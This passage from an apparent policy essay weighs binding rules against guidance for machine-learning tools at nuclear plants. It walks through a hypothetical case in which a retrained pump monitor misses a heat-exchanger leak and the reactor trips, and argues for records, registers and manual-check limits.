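That calculation assumes that the monitor works, which is what the tests are supposed to establish. A plant can also get much of the benefit during the wait by running the monitor alongside its normal tests. Staff would receive the extra warnings and keep the existing protection, and the savings from doing fewer tests would come later.

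New reactors are a harder case because early, stable rules could speed them up, while late rules could delay them. TerraPower, for example, intends to use continuous monitoring to meet the requirements of a new testing code, and aims to have its Wyoming plant online in 2030. If the NRC settled its criteria after the company had chosen its sensors, changes could be expensive.

The complaint that AI rules would duplicate existing ones is right for safety-related equipment. Quality assurance rules already require controlled design changes, independent verification and records, so a second set of forms for AI would add work and little protection. The complaint is much weaker for the many tools that Slider and Voelsing place outside NRC requirements, because there is less to duplicate. Some of those tools can't affect safety at all, and requiring full testing of an assistant for writing meeting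 notes would waste effort. A sensible rule would apply only to tools that can influence important equipment, and would accept existing records that contain the required information.

### Is guidance enough if it doesn't bind?

Guidance can acquire legal force. When a plant owner applies for approval, it often commits to following a regulatory guide. If that commitment becomes part of the plant's licensing basis, inspectors can hold the owner to it. A good guide on learned controllers could therefore work almost as well as a rule, and the NRC could revise it faster.

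Commitments made in applications don't cover tools that need no approval. An owner who installs an advisory monitor on a non-safety pump, for example, files no application. According to the summary of the May 2026 meeting, the NRC is preparing for applications that use monitoring to satisfy its requirements, so its preparations leave out plants that never apply.

Industry pressure could partly substitute for new rules. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its members, and its ratings can affect their insurance costs, so many plants would probably follow its advice on AI even if no law required it. However, the institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell which plants had fallen short.

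People who argue that guidance is enough are also defending an untried system, because the guidance doesn't appear to exist yet. In September 2025, Dennis was still asking the industry whether it preferred NRC guidance or an industry-led approach.

The case for a binding duty is strongest for record-keeping. A plant can improve its training or testing after an accident, but it can't recreate deleted sensor data. Under voluntary guidance, careful plants would probably keep good records, but investigators are more likely to need records from a careless one. A binding rule can also fail if nobody enforces it, as could easily happen with Montana's duty to write a risk policy.

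### A pump monitor after an update

A plant could use a machine-learning monitor on a non-safety pump whose failure can trip the reactor. After a year of good results, staff could cut manual checks from monthly to yearly. They wouldn't need NRC approval, because the testing code doesn't cover this pump.

In May, drifting sensors cause a run of false alarms. The supplier retrains the model on recent data and raises its alarm threshold. On 10 June, a tube starts to leak in the heat exchanger that cools the pump's seals. The monitor's developers chose its inputs without this fault in mind, as in the study by Villarreal and colleagues, and the monitor reports normal operation. On 20 August the seals fail, the pump stops and the reactor trips.

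Under current rules, the plant has to report the trip to the NRC. The written report would describe the leak and the failed seals. It might not mention the monitor and probably wouldn't mention the update.

With recorded inputs and access to both versions of the model, an investigator could replay the ten weeks before the trip.

| Old version | New version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The update removed the warning |
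| No alarm | No alarm | The sensors in use didn't show the leak clearly enough |
| Either result | Alarm | The warning never reached staff, or they ignored it |

Each result calls for a different repair. The plant could restore the old version in the first case, but would need another sensor in the second. In the third, it would have to review its screens and procedures. The investigator would also want to confirm that the version tested was the one that had been running.

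The other duties might have prevented the failure, but none was certain to. The change plan sketched above would have required a full review of the higher threshold in May, but the update could still have passed if the reviewers had tested only the listed faults. Independent testers who picked 20 faults at random from 100 plausible ones would have had a one in five chance of including this leak.

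Manual checks would have been more dependable. If any check during the 71 days of the leak would have found it, monthly checks would have caught it every time, quarterly checks about 78 per cent of the time, and yearly checks 19 per cent of the time. A limit based on the consequences of failure could have kept the monthly checks in place until the monitor had proved able to find the same faults. An engineer who understood that none of the monitor's sensors measured seal cooling would have had a good reason to object to the cut in checks. Regular practice would have kept staff able to do the checks well.

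Suppose that 11 other plants had installed the same update. The NRC could use an accurate register to warn all of them within days of the first replay. Otherwise, they would depend on the supplier to tell them, and the supplier might not know that its software had missed anything.
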